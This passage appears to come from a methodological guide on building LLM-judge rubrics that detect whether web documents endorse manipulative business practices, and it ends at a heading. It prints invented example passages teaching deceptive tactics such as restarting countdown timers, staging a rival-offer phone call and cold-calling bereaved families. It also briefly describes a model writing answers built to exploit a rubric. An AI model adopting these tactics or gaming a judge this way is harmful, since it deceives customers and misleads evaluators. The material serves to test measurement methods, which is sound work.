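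A later test shows the opposite mistake, where a classifier misses real uses of a slur. *Used, Mentioned, or Condemned?* (2026) tests simple classifiers, based on words and word fragments, on posts in Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. In its strictest comparison, 72 posts use a misogynist slur and 72 object to it. The slur is masked in all of them, so a classifier can only go by the surrounding words, such as the Hindi for "wrong" or "stop". The best classifier flagged none of the objections but missed 14 of the 72 real uses.

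So a small model can learn to recognise criticism if critics use a few stock words. That is encouraging for a distilled classifier, but such cues are of limited use. On the study's wider task of detecting misogyny, a model that saw only six cues was almost as accurate as the best one (82.5% against 84.7%), but it scored only 0.59 against 0.71 for consistency across matched pairs.

Neither study covers a case that is common in business writing, in which the author quotes someone and agrees. Here is an invented example:

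> As one sales trainer puts it, "A deadline is a gift to people who can't decide." Here are five ways to give your visitors that gift.

The author both mentions and endorses the trainer's words. Every mention in Gligorić and colleagues' data came from someone arguing against the quoted view, so a prompt modelled on theirs could lead a judge to treat quotation itself as evidence that the author doesn't endorse the view. The judge should first attribute the quoted words to their speaker, and then look at what the author does with them. Ahmed, Nepal and Kautz (2026), in *The Structure and Dynamics of the Online MAHA-sphere*, had a model classify Reddit posts about vaccines, fluoride and other health topics using a similar rule, which labels people who describe somebody else's view by their own stance.

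Sometimes an author quotes someone without comment. A magazine may print an interview in which a shop owner explains his timers and the interviewer never comments on them. The interview text is neutral, but the magazine can still endorse his methods by how it presents the interview, for example under the headline "What every shop can learn from him".

### Irony, fiction and disclaimers

Irony reverses the literal meaning, as in this invented line:

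> By all means tell customers that the sale ends tonight. They'll be delighted to find it still ending tomorrow.

*Large Language Models for Subjective Language Understanding* (Song, Gao and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which GPT-4 classified political stance roughly as well as people did but had trouble with sarcasm. Newer models can still disagree about non-literal language. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) gives the example of a post about a government body that contains the phrase "Kill it with fire!" Under the same rules, Gemma 4 labelled the post safe because it was hyperbole, while Qwen3.5 labelled it a threat. One post can't show how often such disagreements happen.

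In the line about the sale, the second sentence shows the irony because it describes the advice failing. Bluntness alone is a poor sign of irony. The shop guide in the first section admits that nothing expires, but its author gives the advice seriously. A judge that treated such bluntness as satire would miss some of the worst pages in the corpus. When nothing in a page undercuts its advice, the judge should take the advice literally.

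In fiction, the speaker is usually a character. A novel may contain a scene in which a sales manager teaches a trainee to restart the countdown clock, with instructions as complete as those in the set-up guide, but the scene alone doesn't mean the novelist is advising anyone to do it. In a business book, a story like "Maria's shop was failing until she added a countdown" is there to teach a lesson, which the author normally states a paragraph later. The deciding cue is whether the author turns the story into advice for the reader. A novel might still influence a model, since the documents that Tice and colleagues used were about AI characters making good or bad choices, but that effect can't be determined from what the author recommends.

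Disclaimers are easier to handle if the judge checks whether they change the advice. Compare two more invented passages:

> This article is for information only, and we never recommend misleading customers. To stop regular visitors from noticing the restart, vary the length of the countdown.

> Only use a countdown if the offer really ends. Link the clock to the closing date in your promotion settings.

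The first passage gives exactly the same instructions without its first sentence, so a scorer should ignore the disclaimer. The condition in the second passage determines what the reader does, and a shop that follows the advice won't have a fake deadline. Gligorić and colleagues warn that people can use mention to hide their real intent, and that a prompt that protects rebuttals may let through harmful material disguised as a rebuttal. An author who has learned that filters spare educational content can easily add the word "educational".

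### Judging whole web pages

Posts and replies are short, and most do only one thing, but a web page can describe a practice, quote its defenders and recommend something else. For such pages, the best evidence comes from the three labels in Mendu and colleagues' taxonomy. *Safe* pages are unrelated to the harms the taxonomy lists. *Topical* pages discuss a listed harm neutrally, critically or to educate. *Toxic* pages promote a listed harm or give instructions for it.

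To test their judge, they started with a million random web pages and used a deliberately over-inclusive prompt to pick out about 50,000 that might involve a harm. From these they drew a varied sample and had two experts label 491 pages, with fairly good agreement. They then wrote a prompt for GPT-4o, with guidelines on the line between discussing a harm and promoting it. These are its scores for finding Toxic pages:

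| Harm | Toxic pages | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate and violence | 43 | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| Ideological harm | 50 | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| Sexual content | 41 | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| Illegal activities | 21 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Self-inflicted harm | 12 | 0.59 | 0.83 | 0.69 |
| Toxic overall | | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.83 |

The overall F1 of 0.83 probably overstates how well the judge recognises stance. The judge scores highest on sexual content, and it can often identify pornography without considering the author's beliefs. Hate and ideological harm (which includes health disinformation and political radicalisation) depend much more on the author's position, and there the judge missed around 40% of the pages that the experts labelled Toxic. The overall score may also count a page as correct when the judge assigns it to the wrong harm.

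Mendu and colleagues attribute the low scores for hate to what they call reporting pages, which relay one party's hateful statements about another without justifying them. HarmFormer, the classifier they trained on the judge's labels, also mislabels these pages. The news report about the timer is a reporting page, as are most articles about a regulator's case against a shop. Such pages could easily be the largest source of false positives in a corpus of business writing.

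We can only guess which row best predicts the results for business advice. Guides to financial fraud fall under illegal activities, where the F1 is 0.77. But most manipulative sales advice is lawful or at least looks it, and it uses the same vocabulary as honest marketing, which makes it more like ideological harm. A first F1 of around 0.7 would not be surprising.

Even these scores may be optimistic, because Mendu and colleagues refined the prompt on this same set of pages. The prompt also worked much worse with other judges. The F1 fell to 0.64 with Gemini 2 Flash, 0.35 with Gemma 2 27B and 0.06 with a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek's R1, which found only 3% of the Toxic pages. All of these models are old now, and a current one would probably follow the instructions better, but a prompt that is accurate with one model may not be accurate with another.

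The Topical label groups the news report, the shoppers' guide and the column together. That is fine for someone who only wants to know which pages to delete. But to find out whether a corpus contains more criticism of fake timers than approval, the judge has to record which side each author takes.

### Topic first, then side

Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, recorded this for eight policy issues, including the welfare state, migration limits and environmental protection. For each issue, their prompt contains the document, a short description of the issue and examples of support and opposition. The model has to work through three steps:

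1. Decide whether the text discusses the issue. A merely related topic doesn't count.
2. Decide whether the text expresses a position on it.
3. If so, decide whether its overall thrust is for or against.

The model answers "neutral" if the positions in the text are balanced or if the opposite reading is equally plausible. It returns one value for whether the text discusses the issue and another for the stance. This distinguishes an article on pension law that takes no side from a recipe, although both are neutral on pensions. Ahmed and colleagues make the same distinction with a fourth label, *none*, for posts that aren't about the topic. They need it because keyword searches return such posts, and the filter they use to separate "booster dose" from "booster seats" lets some through. A search for "countdown" would similarly return many texts about rocket launches.

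The method transfers well to target practices, with one change. Ceron and colleagues count a text as taking a position only when it states the position explicitly or implies it strongly and unambiguously. Under that rule, the trade overview would probably be scored neutral, and the set-up guide might be too. For a target practice, the second step should also count instructions for carrying out the practice and wording that takes it for granted.

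A separate task in the study suggests that the risk is real. Two models together sorted 2,923 news articles into left-leaning, neutral and right-leaning. They found only 59% of the articles that human readers had called left-leaning, and often labelled the rest of these neutral. An article can lean through its choice of facts without stating an opinion, and polite advice that leaves out the harm works in a similar way.

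To check the stance prompt, Ceron and colleagues had two people label 200 documents from a pretraining corpus on all eight issues. GPT-5.4 mini and Qwen3.6-27B both reached a macro-F1 of 0.81, while a model that always gave the most common answer would have scored about 0.30. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for each label, so rare labels count as much as common ones. The result is good, but the test was small, because only 26 to 68 of the 200 documents expressed a stance, depending on the issue. Ceron and colleagues had also chosen documents close to the eight issues. Precision would be lower in an unselected corpus, where far fewer documents express a stance.

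They then compared the stances in the training data with the models' stances. For each issue, they scored a corpus as (S − O) / (S + O), where S is the number of supporting documents and O the number of opposing ones. In the Pile, an older pretraining corpus, 971 documents supported a larger welfare state and 447 opposed it, for a score of 0.37. To score the models on the same issues, they asked them to agree or disagree with 239 political statements, sampling 2,160 answers to each. The correlation between a model's scores on the eight issues and those of its training data averaged 0.88 over seven pairs of models and datasets.

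That correlation is high, but it comes from only eight issues. For Falcon2, whose correlation was also 0.88, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.46 to 0.98. For Pythia, the model trained on the Pile, the correlation was 0.66 and not statistically significant. Ceron and colleagues say the results show an association and don't establish that changing the data would change the model.

A high correlation between a model and a corpus is also weak evidence that the model got its opinions from that particular corpus, because pretraining corpora closely resemble each other. Their scores correlate at 0.96 on average. For example, the base version of OLMo 3 correlates at 0.92 with its main corpus, Dolma 3, which correlates at 0.96 with RefinedWeb, the corpus used for Falcon2. Those two correlations imply that OLMo 3 must correlate at roughly 0.76 or more with RefinedWeb, even though it never trained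 on it.

Researchers could run the same comparison for business practices by scoring a corpus for and against each practice and asking models whether they would recommend that practice. The list in the previous section also has eight practices, so the result would be just as imprecise. Splitting the practices more finely would help, as would training models on corpora that differ in stance.

### Practices the classifier has never seen

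A classifier can appear to recognise stance when it has only learned the subject. Suppose a training set has 1,000 documents on countdown timers, mostly from marketing blogs, and 1,000 on misclassifying workers as contractors, mostly from newspapers and unions. If 900 of the first group endorse the practice and 900 of the second criticise it, a classifier that flags every page about timers and no page about contractors will be right 90% of the time, both in training and on any test set drawn from the same sources, but it will also flag every page that criticises timers.

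*Topic-held-out testing* exposes this. The researcher leaves one subject, such as hidden fees, out of training and tests the classifier on it. If half the documents on hidden fees endorse them, a classifier that has only learned to recognize timers and contractors can't do better than chance, while one that has learned how people recommend things should still do fairly well.

*Factual Yet One-Sided* (Yang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tests a stance classifier on topics it wasn't trained on. The classifier has 355 million parameters and was built to balance the evidence that a chatbot retrieves on controversial questions. The researchers divided 1,898 documents, labelled for, against or neutral, into six groups of seven topics each. They trained six classifiers, each on five groups, and tested each one on the sixth. The macro-F1 on unseen topics was 0.889. This suggests that a small model can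 learn to recognise stance on new subjects, though arguments about public controversies state their position much more openly than a sales guide does.

The classifier's F1 was 0.973 for neutral documents but only 0.856 for documents in favour and 0.848 for documents against, and most errors were confusions between the two sides. In a corpus of business writing, that would mean mistaking critics for advocates, which a stance classifier is supposed to prevent. All the neutral documents came from Wikipedia, so the classifier may have recognised them by their encyclopedic style.

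The same shortcut would work in business writing if all the endorsing examples came from marketing blogs and all the neutral ones from news sites. Holding out whole practices wouldn't reveal it, because the type of site would still predict the label for the held-out practices. The researcher should therefore hold out some publishers and kinds of writing too. Collecting documents for and against each practice also helps, including posts by marketers who oppose fake deadlines and articles by journalists who recommend them.

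The held-out practice has to differ substantially from the others. Testing on false stock counts after training on fake timers proves little, since the same guides recommend both, often in the same paragraph. Obstructed cancellation or the targeting of grieving customers would be a fairer test. An LLM judge also needs this check, even if it wasn't trained for the task, because the examples in its prompt may all be about timers.

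## What should the rubric tell the judge?

An LLM judge and its rubric form one measuring instrument, so rewording the rubric can change the scores even when the model stays the same. *PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a chatbot that promises a customer 60 days to return electronics when the shop's policy allows 30. If the rubric's only criteria are that answers be helpful, factual and clear, the judge may score this answer highly because it reads well.

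Roy and colleagues check that each criterion in a rubric measures one behaviour, contains no contradictions, depends only on what the judge can see, describes high and low scores concretely, and makes clear when it applies. They designed these checks for rubrics that predict which chatbot answers people prefer, and they say that hard policy constraints are out of scope. The checks are still useful for a rubric that scores documents.

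### The Safety Pretraining prompt

*Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o-mini to score web pages from 0 (safe) to 5 (highly unsafe), then used the scores to build a filter for pretraining data. The prompt mixes criteria about a text's tone, its topic and what it encourages people to do, which the table separates.

| Score | Tone | Topic | Advice and encouragement |
|---|---|---|---|
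| 0 | Respectful | No violence, adult themes or illegal activity | |
| 1 | Mild profanity | Alcohol, mild romance, stressful subjects | |
| 2 | Minor insults, sarcasm | Brief mention of politics, religion or controversy | Mild financial, legal or medical advice without a disclaimer |
| 3 | Insults to social groups | Brief mention of weapons, self-harm or crime | |
| 4 | Strong profanity, slurs | Conspiracy theories, detailed references to illegal activity | Detailed advice that could lead to harm, encouragement of self-harm or violence |
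| 5 | Hate speech, threats | Graphic adult content involving illegal activity | Promoting or teaching illegal or harmful actions |

The judge gives each page the highest score for which any line of the rubric fits. A page that lists a suicide helpline number can therefore score 3 for mentioning self-harm, while a page of stock tips with no disclaimer scores 2.

The shop guide from the first section, which explains how to restart a checkout timer, could get almost any score because the prompt doesn't determine which one is right. A judge could give it a 0 for its respectful language and harmless topic, or a 2 for offering financial advice without a disclaimer. A judge that treats false deadlines as harmful could give it a 5 for teaching a harmful action.

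Compare an invented passage from an exposé:

> Managers told new staff to "scare the shit out of the pensioners". The firm committed fraud by scripting staff to say, falsely, that bailiffs were on the way and then charging £200 to call them off.

The exposé gets at least a 4, both for its profanity and its detailed account of a crime, although its author condemns everything she describes. Deleting every page that scores 3 or more would remove the exposé but keep the shop guide, unless the judge happened to consider fake timers harmful.

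The prompt's worked example doesn't help either. A writer says that "we should overthrow the government", and the sample answer is a 4 with the reason "illegal activity". According to the accompanying explanation, the text advocates an illegal act, but promoting illegal actions is one of the criteria for a 5. The reason also names only a topic, so it would fit a news report about a coup just as well.

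Maini and colleagues wanted a broad safety filter that missed very little. They also rewrote harmful pages with added context instead of simply discarding them, so flagging an exposé did less harm than it would if flagged pages were deleted. The prompt's faults matter mainly to someone reusing it to measure endorsement.

### Separate questions

A rubric for endorsement should start by defining the target practices, with a list and a general test for practices that aren't on it. The judge then needs to answer four questions in order. Is a target practice present? Who is speaking? What is the author's stance? Does the author acknowledge the harm?

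Splitting a judgement into questions doesn't always make it more accurate. *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (Huynh, Shelby and colleagues, 2026) compares LLM and expert ratings of how well 250 chatbot answers followed their instructions. It measures agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two raters rank everything in the same order and 0 when their rankings are unrelated. Tau was 0.464 when GPT-4o answered each yes/no question in a separate call, but 0.167 when it answered them all in one call, and its single-call answers leaned heavily towards yes. The drop was nearly the same for Llama 3.1 70B. In essay scoring the difference was much smaller, and agreement was sometimes higher with a single call.

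However, a single overall rating did better than both versions, with a tau of 0.536. Huynh and colleagues suspect that the problem was how they combined the answers. They used the share of yes answers as the score, which gives a trivial requirement the same weight as an essential one. A rubric for endorsement can avoid this by using only the stance question to decide whether a document endorses a practice and recording the answer about harm separately.

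Asking each question in a separate call costs more because the judge has to reread the document each time. Four questions about each of 10,000 documents would take 40,000 calls. But if the first question is whether the document mentions a target practice, and only 500 documents do, the judge needs to answer the other three questions only for those 500, which brings the total down to 11,500 calls.

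Splitting the document into claims is riskier than splitting the rubric into questions. Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, tested judges that compare an answer with a reference text. Splitting the answer into claims worked poorly where the correct label depended on completeness. On one of three datasets, judges that instead split the reference and checked whether the answer covered each part were 12.5 to 21.3 percentage points more accurate than judges that made one overall judgement. Completeness matters for business writing too, because an author who normalises a practice leaves out the harm. A judge that checked the shop guide claim by claim might object to little of it, so the rubric has to ask whether the author mentions the harm.

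The questions should also be concrete. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) compares five LLM judges with three people. For ratings of task quality, agreement between the judges and the people was 88% as high as agreement among the people, but on two more subjective rubrics it was only 58% and 66% as high. Even a small judge can do well on narrow yes/no items. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that a 20-billion-parameter open model matched human annotators on 89.3% of 664 items about the reasoning in a model's answers.

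LLM judges can still err mostly in one direction on yes/no items. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), they agreed with experts on 89 to 98% of the items the experts marked as violated, but on only 22 to 49% of those marked as satisfied, probably because the judges gave less credit than the experts did for partly meeting a requirement. A judge that strict might ignore a half-hearted admission that customers lose out, so the question about harm needs a middle answer between yes and no.

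### Quotations, examples and output

Maini and colleagues tried cheaper judges on 128 random web pages. Llama models often gave a 4 or 5 to texts that both GPT-4o-mini and human reviewers scored 0. One Llama model gave a 4 to an article about motorised sunglasses that opens with a joke about the sun, for a "suggestion of self-harm and potential radiation exposure". A small Qwen model gave a page of Christmas worksheets a 3 for "illegal activity".

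Nothing on the worksheet page supports that reason. A rubric that requires the judge to quote its evidence would help expose such mistakes. A short program can check whether the quoted words occur in the document and reject the answer if they don't. Few other criteria are this easy to automate. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) had a model search 75 criteria for any that one of four simple programs could check in place of a judge, and it found none.

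A judge can quote a text accurately and still misread it, as the Llama model could have done with the joke about the sun. Asking a judge to explain itself doesn't guarantee a better verdict either. Han and Kim compared six versions of a rubric on medical conversations, and the least accurate was the official one, which asks for an explanation before the verdict. Whether quotations improve accuracy therefore needs to be measured for each judge.

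The judge should give its evidence before its score. The Safety Pretraining format puts the score first and the reason second. A language model writes from left to right, so unless it has reasoned beforehand, the reason can only justify a score it has already given.

The rubric also needs an "undecidable" answer. In Ceron and colleagues' stance prompt, "neutral" covers both texts that balance two positions and texts that allow opposite readings. It is better to separate them, because a news report can clearly take no side, while a paragraph that breaks off before the author comments leaves the author's stance unknown. If the judge marks many texts undecidable, either the excerpts are too short or the rubric is unclear.

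Examples help most when they resemble what the judge has to score. In Huynh and colleagues' essay tests, adding three examples and some context raised GPT-4o's tau for word choice from 0.452 to 0.554. In the instruction-following tests, where the examples came from different tasks, tau barely changed. For stance, the most useful examples are probably near-identical passages with different answers, because they keep the judge from relying on the topic.

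Finally, the output format has to be readable by a program, such as JSON, a standard way of writing labelled fields as text. Llama models got the JSON wrong about a quarter of the time in Maini and colleagues' first experiments. Han and Kim used providers' tools for enforcing a format and got only 27 unreadable outputs from 129,770 requests, but they found that one provider's batch service hadn't been enforcing it. Unreadable answers need a retry and, if that fails, their own label, because counting them as "no practice found" would hide the failures in the largest category.

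### An illustrative rubric

The rubric below is an invented, untested example. For simplicity, it puts all the questions in one prompt. It includes a fifth question to identify essays like Carr's defence of bluffing. It treats every endorsement alike and leaves open how finely to grade them.

> **Task**
>
> Decide whether the author of the document endorses any of the practices below. Ignore whether the language is rude, the subject is unpleasant or the practice is legal.
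>
> **Practices**
>
> - *False scarcity*: inventing a deadline or a low stock count.
> - *False claims*: stating as fact something the seller knows is untrue.
> - *Hidden fees*: not revealing a compulsory charge until the buyer is about to pay.
> - *Obstructed cancellation*: making it so hard to leave that customers give up.
> - *Wearing down*: using guilt, shame or exhaustion to get a yes.
> - *Targeting distress*: seeking out grieving, indebted or frightened people because they accept worse terms.
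> - *Invented facts*: using words or behaviour to make the other side in a negotiation believe in a rival offer or other important fact that isn't real.
> - *False limit*: lying about the most one will pay or the least one will accept.
> - *Misclassified workers*: calling staff contractors to avoid an employer's obligations, while controlling them like employees.
> - *Other*: anything else that benefits the person using it at someone else's expense, and that either would fail if the other person knew what the author tells the reader, or makes refusing tiring, shameful or costly for reasons unrelated to the offer.
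>
> Keeping quiet about one's own limits and plans is not a listed practice.
>
> **Questions**
>
> Answer in this order, once for each practice you find.
>
> 1. Is the practice present? Copy the words that show it. If you can't find any, leave the practice out.
> 2. Who is speaking in those words? Answer "author", "someone quoted" or "character". If it isn't the author, look for the author's own view before you answer question 3.
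> 3. What is the author's stance? First copy the words that decide it.
>    - "Endorses": the author recommends the practice, teaches the reader to do it, defends it or assumes that the reader should do it.
>    - "Opposes": the author criticises the practice or helps people resist it.
>    - "Takes no side": the author reports the practice without doing any of the above. Saying that it is common or effective is not enough for "endorses".
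>    - "Undecidable": the text ends too early to tell, or supports two of these answers equally well.
> 4. Does the author acknowledge harm to the person on the receiving end? Answer "yes", "mentioned but dismissed" or "no". Fines, complaints and lost sales for the person using the practice don't count. Don't let this answer change your answer to question 3.
> 5. Does the author defend the practice against a moral objection, with reasons? Answer "yes" or "no".
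>
> **Unclear cases**
>
> - If nothing in the text suggests that a deadline, claim or offer is false, assume that it is true.
> - Ignore a disclaimer unless it changes what the reader would do.
> - Take advice literally unless something in the text undercuts it.
> - Treat a story as advice only if the author offers it as an example to follow.
>
> **Examples**
>
> - "Make customers phone to cancel, and keep the line short-staffed." *Obstructed cancellation, endorses.*
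> - "If they make you phone to cancel and nobody answers, cancel by letter and keep a copy." *Obstructed cancellation, opposes.*
> - "Customers had to phone to cancel, the regulator found, and the firm kept the line short-staffed." *Obstructed cancellation, takes no side.*
> - "Let customers cancel by phone or online." *No practice.*
> - "Read the death notices on Monday and ring the families before they compare prices." *Targeting distress, endorses.*
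> - "Bereaved families rarely compare prices, so give them a printed list and a day to read it." *No practice.*
>
> **Output**
>
> Return a JSON list with one entry per practice, or an empty list. Each entry has the fields "practice", "evidence", "speaker", "stance_evidence", "stance", "harm" and "argued", in that order.

### A passage from a negotiation guide

This invented passage is difficult because its author quotes a liar, distances himself from him and never tells a lie in so many words:

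> You don't have to tell a seller how long you can wait. A dealer I used to know went further. He would say, "There's always another van, even when there isn't." I never had the nerve for that. Instead, I have my brother ring me halfway through, step outside, and come back looking at my watch. I don't say a word about the call. Nine times out of ten the price has moved by the time I sit down. It's a bit theatrical, I know, but nobody is forcing them to sell. Try it on something cheap first.

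The first sentence recommends silence about one's own plans, which the rubric excludes. The lie about a rival offer is the dealer's, so the judge has to look for the author's view of it. "I never had the nerve" expresses timidity and doesn't condemn the lie. The author then describes a quieter version of the trick. He says nothing false, but the staged call leads the seller to believe in a nonexistent rival offer, and the rubric covers behaviour as well as words. The last sentence recommends his habit to readers.

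Applied by hand, the rubric gives this output:

```json
[
  {
    "practice": "Invented facts",
    "evidence": "have my brother ring me halfway through, step outside, and come back looking at my watch",
    "speaker": "author",
    "stance_evidence": "Try it on something cheap first.",
    "stance": "endorses",
    "harm": "no",
    "argued": "no"
  }
]
```

The answer about harm is open to dispute. "A bit theatrical" is a remark about style, but another judge might read the whole sentence as dismissing an unfairness to the seller and answer "mentioned but dismissed". The answer about stance would be the same either way, which is a good reason to keep the two questions separate.

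Deleting the last sentence makes the passage harder to judge. In a guide to negotiation, "What I do is" still reads as advice. But if the judge sees only the passage and not the guide's title, it could equally be from a memoir, and "undecidable" would be a fair answer.

### Changing the model or the wording

A rubric that works with one model can make another flag too much or too little. The Llama models in Maini and colleagues' tests flagged far too much. Mendu and colleagues' prompt had a low F1 with models other than GPT-4o, mainly because they missed harmful pages. GPT-4o had a precision of 0.87 and a recall of 0.79, compared with 0.76 and 0.55 for Gemini 2 Flash and 0.71 and 0.23 for Gemma 2 27B. Gemma missed more than three quarters of the harmful pages, but spot-checking only the pages it flagged would hardly reveal this, because most of those were harmful.

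Some models are built to classify text into categories supplied in the prompt. Mendu and colleagues tested one of them, Meta's safety classifier Llama Guard, on short texts. Its F1 was 0.66 with the categories it was trained on, 0.68 with detailed descriptions of the dataset's own categories, and 0.70 with two examples per category. GPT-4o scored 0.80 with a prompt that Mendu and colleagues wrote. A written policy made little difference to Llama Guard, at least for familiar harms such as hate and violence, and the model could well perform worse on something as unfamiliar as false scarcity.

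General-purpose models' verdicts depend on both the content of the policy they are given and its layout. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, had four small commercial models judge whether AI agents had behaved safely under a written policy. Replacing a strict version of the policy with a lenient one changed 32 to 71% of verdicts, almost always from unsafe to safe, as it should.

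They then made changes that three annotators had certified as preserving the meaning. Moving the exceptions from individual clauses to a section at the front changed 6.4 to 9.1% of verdicts in three of the four models, beyond the variation from rerunning the same prompt. Adding irrelevant details such as version numbers changed 2.5 to 10.5%, mostly from safe to unsafe. A larger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed no extra changes under the certified rewrites, but its verdicts differed between runs of an identical prompt 6.3% of the time.

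These were records of what AI agents did, so the rates for web pages may differ, but the precautions take little effort. Once the rubric is final, its wording and order should stay fixed for the whole corpus, and the file name should include version numbers. A researcher who changes the model or the layout should rescore the labelled documents before using the new results. Otherwise, an apparent difference between two corpora might come from someone moving a paragraph in the rubric.

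### Revising the rubric

The first draft of any rubric will contain mistakes, which researchers can find by comparing the judge's answers with human labels. To do this fairly, they divide the labelled documents into a *development set*, which they use to improve the rubric, and a *test set*, which they use once at the end to measure how well it works.

Documents from the same website or publisher should all go in either the development set or the evaluation set, because two pages from the same sales blog may share whole paragraphs. Han and Kim split news articles and conversations by source, putting 20% of the sources in the development set and 80% in the evaluation set. They didn't extract the human labels for the evaluation set until they had finalized the rubrics, judge settings and sample.

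Editing a rubric repeatedly and keeping the version that scores best can produce an apparent improvement that is only luck. Suppose 20 versions of a rubric all have a true accuracy of 80%, and a researcher tests each on 200 development documents. The standard error of each result is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 200), or about 2.8 percentage points. If the errors were independent, the best of the 20 would score about 5 points too high on average. Versions of one rubric share many of their errors, so the real inflation is smaller, but the best version's development score will still tend to overstate its accuracy.

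For each criterion, Roy and colleagues collect correct answers, false positives, false negatives, borderline cases and cases where the judge is unstable. A model then proposes edits from a fixed list, such as stating when the criterion applies, replacing an abstract phrase with something observable, or adding an example of a false positive. They cap each criterion at 150 words, which keeps it from becoming a list of past mistakes. They accept an edit only if it makes the criterion harder to exploit on development data without making the judges much less consistent.

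One study measured how easy a rubric is to exploit by having a model write answers that violate a criterion but look good under it. Edits to the rubric lowered the share of these attacks that succeeded from 46.4% to 36.0%, with almost no loss of agreement between judges. These percentages are approximate, because when the model that verified the attacks reported one, human annotators agreed only 72.7% of the time. The same method could work for a manipulation rubric if a model wrote polite guides to deception and a researcher looked for the ones that the judge passes.

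The *invented facts* entry in the illustrative rubric gives an example of such an edit. A first draft might have read "claiming to have a rival offer that doesn't exist". A judge could reasonably decide that the man with the helpful brother claims nothing, and leave the practice out. Adding "through words or behaviour" fixes this and also covers a seller who leaves a fake contract on the desk, whereas adding "including staged phone calls" would fix only this one document. If most edits fix only one document, the rubric is starting to overfit to the development set.

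Rewriting the clauses that several LLM judges disagree about can make the judges more consistent without bringing them closer to human experts, so it isn't a reliable substitute for using human labels. Han and Kim tested this method with five current models from three companies. On news summaries, the judges' agreement with each other, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect and 0 is chance), rose by 0.069 from 0.577. Rewriting the same number of other clauses at random had almost no effect on it. The judges' agreement with human experts didn't improve, and on two other datasets neither kind of agreement rose by a clear margin.

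Roy and colleagues' comparison of existing rubrics also suggests that judges can agree fairly well on a rubric that is easy to exploit. Attacks succeeded most often (51.7%) against a rubric with fairly good agreement (an alpha of 0.558) and least often (29.7%) against the one with the lowest agreement (0.319). Disagreement between judges is still an easy way to choose which documents people should look at next.

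LLM judging is cheap compared with human labelling. Han and Kim's 129,770 requests cost $236.69, or about a fifth of a cent each, though their texts were mostly shorter than a web page. Labelled documents that the people writing the rubric haven't seen are scarce. If the final test goes badly and they revise the rubric in response, the test documents become part of the development set, and the next version needs a new test set from different websites.

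## Should the label be yes or no, a graded scale, or several scores?

Under the illustrative rubric, "endorses" covers both a trade article that treats fake deadlines as standard and a blogger who urges shops to use them and calls the critics naive. That single label is enough for someone who wants to delete both, but someone studying how business writing presents deception needs to tell them apart, since casual acceptance is probably much more common there than open advocacy.

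An *endorsement grade* separates the two. The scale below is another illustration, which nobody has tested.

| Grade | What the author does with the target practice |
|---|---|
| 0 | Criticises it or warns people about it |
| 1 | Reports or explains it without taking sides |
| 2 | Presents it as ordinary |
| 3 | Recommends it |
| 4 | Recommends it and dismisses an objection to it |

Grades of 2 (normalisation) and above count as endorsement. A document that doesn't contain the practice being scored gets no grade, because a 0 would count it as criticism. For example, a recipe shouldn't count as criticism of fake deadlines. A document also gets no grade if its author's stance can't be determined.

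Grades 0 and 1 match the rubric's "opposes" and "takes no side", and grades 2 to 4 divide "endorses" into three. To separate grade 3 from grade 2, the judge needs one more question: does the author advise the reader to adopt the practice? Instructions for someone who has already chosen the practice, like those in the timer set-up guide, stay at grade 2. The rubric's existing questions about harm and moral objections identify grade 4.

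### Five documents scored three ways

These passages are invented.

| Document | Passage |
|---|---|
| Advice column | Some funeral firms ring families within a day of a death, hoping they won't compare prices. Hang up and get three quotes. |
| News report | The gym accepted cancellations only by registered letter, the tribunal heard, and went on charging members whose letters it said had never arrived. |
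| Staff handbook | The morning shift takes the new death notices and rings each family before they have compared prices. Older leads go to the afternoon shift. |
| Web shop tip | Show hesitant visitors a countdown that restarts at zero. It's the cheapest way to lift sales. |
| Sales blog | Tell buyers that someone else wants the car, even if nobody does. Purists call it lying, but everybody in this trade does it. |

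The table below gives each one a yes/no label, a grade, and separate scores for stance, severity and explicitness. *Severity* is how badly the practice can hurt its target, on a scale from 1 to 3. *Explicitness* is 1 if readers have to infer the author's position and 2 if the author states it.

| Document | Endorses? | Grade | Stance | Severity | Explicitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice column | No | 0 | Against | 3 | 2 |
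| News report | No | 1 | None | 2 | – |
| Staff handbook | Yes | 2 | For | 3 | 1 |
| Web shop tip | Yes | 3 | For | 1 | 2 |
| Sales blog | Yes | 4 | For | 2 | 2 |

Yes/no labels don't distinguish a corpus full of warnings from one full of neutral reports, or the handbook, the tip and the blog from one another. If researchers later decide that normalisation is too mild to delete, they have to score the whole corpus again.

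The grade solves both problems but doesn't show how harmful a tactic is. A filter that deletes everything at grade 3 or above removes the countdown tip and keeps the handbook, although calling bereaved families does much more harm than a countdown clock that restarts. The order at the top of the scale is also debatable. The blog ranks above the tip because its author dismisses an objection, but he at least tells readers that some people call the tactic lying.

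With separate scores, a researcher can find the handbook by searching for documents that favour a practice of severity 3. But these scores don't record the blogger's dismissal of the objection, and the news report has no explicitness score. Somebody also has to decide whether an open endorsement of a mild practice is worse than a tacit endorsement of a severe one. Each of the six combinations of severity and explicitness also needs checking, and if a test set has 100 endorsing documents, some combinations may contain only a handful.

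Researchers could assign each practice a severity in a table instead of asking a judge to score it. Severity depends mostly on the practice, which the rubric already records, and researchers could change the table later without rescoring any documents. The table's severity would be wrong for some documents, since a false deadline on a loan offer can do more damage than one on a sofa sale.

### Is a yes or no easier to agree on?

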